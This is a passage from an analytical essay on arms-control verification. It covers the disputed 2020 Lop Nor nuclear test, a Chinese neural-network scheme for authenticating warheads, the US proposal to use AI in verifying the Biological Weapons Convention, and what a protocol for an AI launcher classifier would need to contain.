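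The position was decisive because other seismologists could calculate it from their own stations, without settling the difficult question of whether the waves looked more like an explosion or an earthquake. A secret test under the sea floor would also have been much harder to arrange than one in a tunnel on land. In a dispute over a launcher, the parties can look for similar facts before they argue about a classifier's score. For example, the score matters much less if the flagged tile is on an island with no road, bridge or ferry.

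### Lop Nor in 2020

On 6 February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, said in Geneva that China had conducted secret nuclear explosive tests, including one on 22 June 2020. President Trump had said a few months earlier that the United States might resume testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, DiNanno mentioned that statement immediately before making his accusation. China denied the charge and called it a pretext for American tests.

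The test-ban organisation replied the same day. CTBTO (2026) stated that its network had detected nothing on that date consistent with a nuclear test explosion, and that more detailed analysis had not changed this. The network can detect explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3% of the Hiroshima bomb.

On 17 February, Christopher Yeaw, a US assistant secretary of state, described a single explosion of magnitude 2.75, which a station in Kazakhstan had recorded from about 720 kilometres away. Deccan Chronicle's *US Reveals New Details of Alleged Chinese Nuclear Test* reports that he ruled out both a mining blast and an earthquake. He also said China had used decoupling, detonating a device in a large underground cavity to weaken the seismic waves.

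In a second statement that day, the CTBTO said its network had recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart, both far below 500 tonnes, and that it could not assess their cause with confidence from this data alone. The approximate coordinates it gave are about 60 kilometres apart, which is hard to reconcile with a single explosion unless the positions are very uncertain.

The organisation's two answers are compatible, but a reader could easily think it had changed its mind. The first concerned whether anything looked like a nuclear test, and the second described what the instruments had recorded. A body running a launcher classifier could cause the same confusion by publishing only labels, because "no launcher" might mean an empty field or a faint shape that scored just below the threshold. It should also publish the score and the threshold.

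Independent experts were less certain than Yeaw. Ben Dando of NORSAR, a Norwegian institute that monitors nuclear tests, told NPR that the ratios of different seismic waves were consistent with an explosion (*U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*, 2026). But the signal was weak and came from one station, so a natural event remained possible. Yeaw declined to say whether the United States had other intelligence. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* found no conclusive evidence for or against the accusation in satellite images.

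The choice of software also changes what the record contains. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, reprocessed the organisation's own data for a region around the site from 21 to 23 June 2020. The official bulletin lists one event for that period, while Kitov's method produced 30, including 12 on 22 June. The standard software looks for a jump in wave energy above the background. Kitov's looks for signals with the same shape as recordings of 76 earlier events, so it can pick up weaker signals, but mainly those from near an earlier event.

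Most of the 30 events were in places already known to be active, and 20 occurred within the same nine hours of the day, which Kitov takes as a sign of mining and other industry. He does not identify any of them as a nuclear test, and no analyst has reviewed them. His results show that two reasonable ways of processing the same recordings can give very different lists of events. A state with access to all the data could therefore still dispute an accusation by disputing the software.

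Decoupling, or muffling a test by setting it off in a large cavity, makes the question even harder. Dando estimated that an ordinary explosion of this magnitude would have a yield equivalent to perhaps tens of tons of TNT, but that a large cavity could hide hundreds of tons or even a kiloton. The same weak signal could therefore come from a natural tremor, a tiny test or a larger test that China muffled. Kitov calculates that hiding one kiloton would take a cavity about 20 metres in radius, and warns that vaporised rock could leak through cracks and reveal the test. Daley writes that opponents of a test ban have long assumed the most favourable conditions for decoupling and treated any remaining possibility of cheating as grounds for rejecting the ban.

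On 30 September 2026, the US nuclear security agency set off chemical explosives underground to improve its detection of low-yield nuclear tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026). Trevithick (2026) reports in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* that the experiment imitated a decoupled nuclear blast. It should improve American analysis, but an explosion at an American site cannot show how the rock at Lop Nor carries seismic waves. Measuring that would require instruments in China. The test-ban treaty provides for on-site inspections only after it enters into force, which still requires ratification by nine states, including the United States and China.

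### Neural networks that authenticate warheads

A treaty that limited warheads in storage would need a way to confirm that an object is a warhead. *Quantifying Privacy in Nuclear Warhead Authentication Protocols* (2018) requires any such method to accept real warheads, reject hoaxes and keep design information secret. Fear of leaking that information has kept these methods out of practical use for more than fifty years.

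One approach is an information barrier, a machine that measures a warhead but displays only "yes" or "no". Each side then has to trust that the other has not built a back door into the electronics. Glaser, Barak and Goldston (2014), in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, proposed a method that avoids the need for that trust. The host preloads a set of detectors with a negative image of a genuine warhead, called the template. Neutrons passing through a matching warhead bring every detector to about the same level, so the inspector sees a uniform result that reveals nothing about the design. The method depends entirely on the template being genuine, a weakness that *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) notes for all template methods.

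A team at the China Institute of Atomic Energy wants to replace the template with a neural network. Lyu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Verification Technical Scheme for Deep Learning Algorithm*, set out roughly this procedure:

1. The host declares its nuclear material.
2. Under the host's supervision, the inspectors model the declared items. The two sides then simulate many measurements and train the network together.
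3. They seal the trained program so that neither can alter it.
4. They prepare numbered detectors and plastic rods together. The inspectors choose a set at random, and the host checks the numbers.
5. The host arranges the rods in a wall, in a pattern that it keeps secret, between the warhead and the detectors.
6. The inspectors fire neutrons at the warhead and feed the detector readings into the program, which classifies the object as real or fake.

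The wall has 400 holes, with rods in 60% of them, and it scatters the neutrons so that the readings no longer show the warhead's outline. Lyu and colleagues tested the scheme only in computer simulations, with 1,024 detectors. One of their warheads was a simplified design from a 1990 publication, with 12 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium. They made fakes by reducing the enrichment to 49% or removing 4 kilograms of the uranium. They also tested loose uranium with the same mass and enrichment as a warhead, which they wanted the network to classify as real. It did, and they took this as evidence that the network does not depend on the warhead's design.

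The Star's *China unveils world's first AI nuke inspector* (2025), a reprinted South China Morning Post report, credits the network with "extremely high accuracy". The paper gives no accuracy figure or number of test cases, and it withholds the other designs as classified. Outsiders therefore cannot estimate how often the network would accept a fake.

The treatment of loose uranium is a more basic problem. If the network classifies it as a warhead, a state can hand over a box of uranium for dismantlement and keep the weapon. A state with tonnes of spare uranium could accept that loss. The scheme checks whether an object contains enough highly enriched uranium for a chain reaction, which is useful for a treaty on nuclear material but not for one that counts warheads. The simulations also do not cover plutonium, which many warheads contain.

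Lyu and colleagues justify repeated measurements with a puzzle about a ring-shaped tunnel blocked by a password-locked door. One person goes in, and another calls out which side to come back from. Without the password, the first person can obey only half the time, so the chance of bluffing through 16 rounds is 1 in 65,536. That calculation does not carry over to the network, because a fake that the network accepts due to a gap in its training could be accepted in all 16 rounds.

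More rounds may also reveal more about the warhead. The host changes the pattern of rods, but inspectors who kept all the readings could average them, which would tend to cancel the random patterns and might bring back a blurred outline of the warhead. The paper does not calculate how much an inspector could learn this way. Removing the template also does not fully remove the need for trust, because the simulated training examples start from the host's declaration. Inspectors who saw enough of the real designs to check those examples would learn the secret. *Quantifying Privacy in Nuclear Warhead Authentication Protocols* proposes measuring how much an inspector learns from a protocol, which would be a sensible next test.

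The scheme addresses the ownership question because the two sides train and seal the network together. According to The Star, the team still has to persuade China's military that the system won't leak secrets, and persuade other countries to give up their existing methods.

### The Biological Weapons Convention proposal

At the UN General Assembly on 23 September 2025, President Trump proposed an AI verification system "that everyone can trust" for the Biological Weapons Convention. The convention bans biological weapons but has no verification system, and the United States refused to support a draft of one in 2001.

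Fluegel (2025) reports in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* that Russia called Trump's UN proposal "brilliant". Experts were divided over how much AI could help, and none expected it to solve the problem alone. Some doubt that anyone can verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention at all, because the same equipment and processes can produce a medicine or a weapon. Fluegel thought diplomats should treat the speech as a political opening and look for other uses of AI, such as scanning public information for signs of secret programmes.

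The United States followed up with a lunchtime event in Geneva on 15 December 2025. According to The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed*, a critical account, the US published no plan beforehand. DiNanno suggested using AI to help states fill in their voluntary reports, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He mentioned verification only in the last paragraph of his remarks and did not connect it with AI. When a campaigner asked how anyone would prepare AI for verification and make sure it worked, the speakers avoided the questions.

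The convention's working group did not finish its report that month and scheduled three more one-week sessions for 2026. The draft report provided for a new group to develop compliance and verification measures. Russia blocked the agenda of the annual meeting that followed, so the meeting lasted one day.

The proposal lacks a definition of the object to find, which was the first thing the launcher classifier needed. Daley cites work by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe comparing missile silos, which are large and distinctive, with fermenters, which can make beer, vaccines or biological agents. Developers could train a classifier to recognise a fermenter, but the treaty does not prohibit fermenters. To recognise a violation, the classifier would need information about what the fermenter is used for, and governments would have to agree on labelled examples of illegal work that no state admits to doing.

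### Whether needing automation rules out agreement

Sara Al-Sayed argues that if states need automation because they distrust each other, that distrust will also keep them from agreeing on the automated system. Her objection applies to all these schemes. Korda has replied that his proposal is a fallback for when inspections are not available.

Al-Sayed's objection is strongest against an agreed model. To build one, the two governments have to agree on images, labels, thresholds and updates, which takes at least as much cooperation as agreeing where inspectors may go. The objection is weaker against national models, since each government can run its own without the other's approval. Distrust is also only one reason for automation, since a government that trusted its partner fairly well would still have more imagery than its analysts could read.

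States that distrust each other can still reach agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated verification because they distrusted each other, and their dispute over the yields of nuclear tests ended with each firing a nuclear device while the other's scientists took measurements. But both governments had a political reason to settle, which no technical system can provide.

Korda's reply only partly answers the objection. His plan B still depends on the active help of a host that will not admit inspectors. Governments may also come to see the substitute as good enough and stop asking for inspections. An interim agreement could reduce this risk by setting an expiry date and requiring talks on inspections before then.

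### What an agreed protocol would have to contain

A protocol for the launcher search would need at least the following provisions:

1. A written definition of the object and the area, including how to treat training vehicles, launchers without missiles and launchers in transit.
2. A statement of what a flag can justify. It should allow one government to ask a question, but never count as a finding of violation.
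3. Rules for the images, covering which sensors the parties may cite as evidence, how they deposit hashes, who may see the originals and when the parties delete the rest.
4. A full deposit of any model that a party wants to cite, with its code, seeds, software settings and threshold, made before the date of the disputed image.
5. Required detection and false alarm rates, with confidence intervals, from tests on launchers that neither side used for training.
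6. A procedure for updates, in which both sides rerun the old and new versions on the same reference tiles and on any tile still in dispute.
7. A timetable for answers. The accuser might have to hand over the image, the score and a measurement of the vehicle, and the accused might then have three days to show that vehicle in the open for a satellite or an inspector.
8. A panel of experts whom both sides trust, with access to material that neither will publish.

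The fifth provision is the hardest to negotiate because tests reveal sensitive information. Daley recommends tests with agreed assumptions about how a cheater would behave, disclosed funding and independent replication. For sensitive cases, a cleared panel would publish its conclusions and the range of uncertainty but keep the methods secret. For launchers, the host could hide some of its own vehicles at a test range and let the panel run both sides' models on the images. The panel would report only the number found, so the other side would get no new training images. The host would still choose the camouflage netting, and might save its best netting for the launchers it wanted to hide from the other side.

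The parties can begin such tests before they have a treaty. The Group of Scientific Experts, an international body of seismologists, spent two decades developing and testing methods that governments later adopted for the test-ban treaty. Daley thinks that is too long for AI and suggests short exercises that the parties can revise, perhaps starting with unofficial ones.

The protocol must also say what happens if the panel cannot decide. Under New START, the parties could take an unresolved question to the consultative commission. A successor treaty would need a similar procedure that permits "unresolved" as an answer and specifies a next step, such as a site visit or a month of more frequent satellite passes. In the Lop Nor dispute, the test-ban organisation could say that it was unable to determine the cause, but it had no power to send inspectors because the treaty was not in force.
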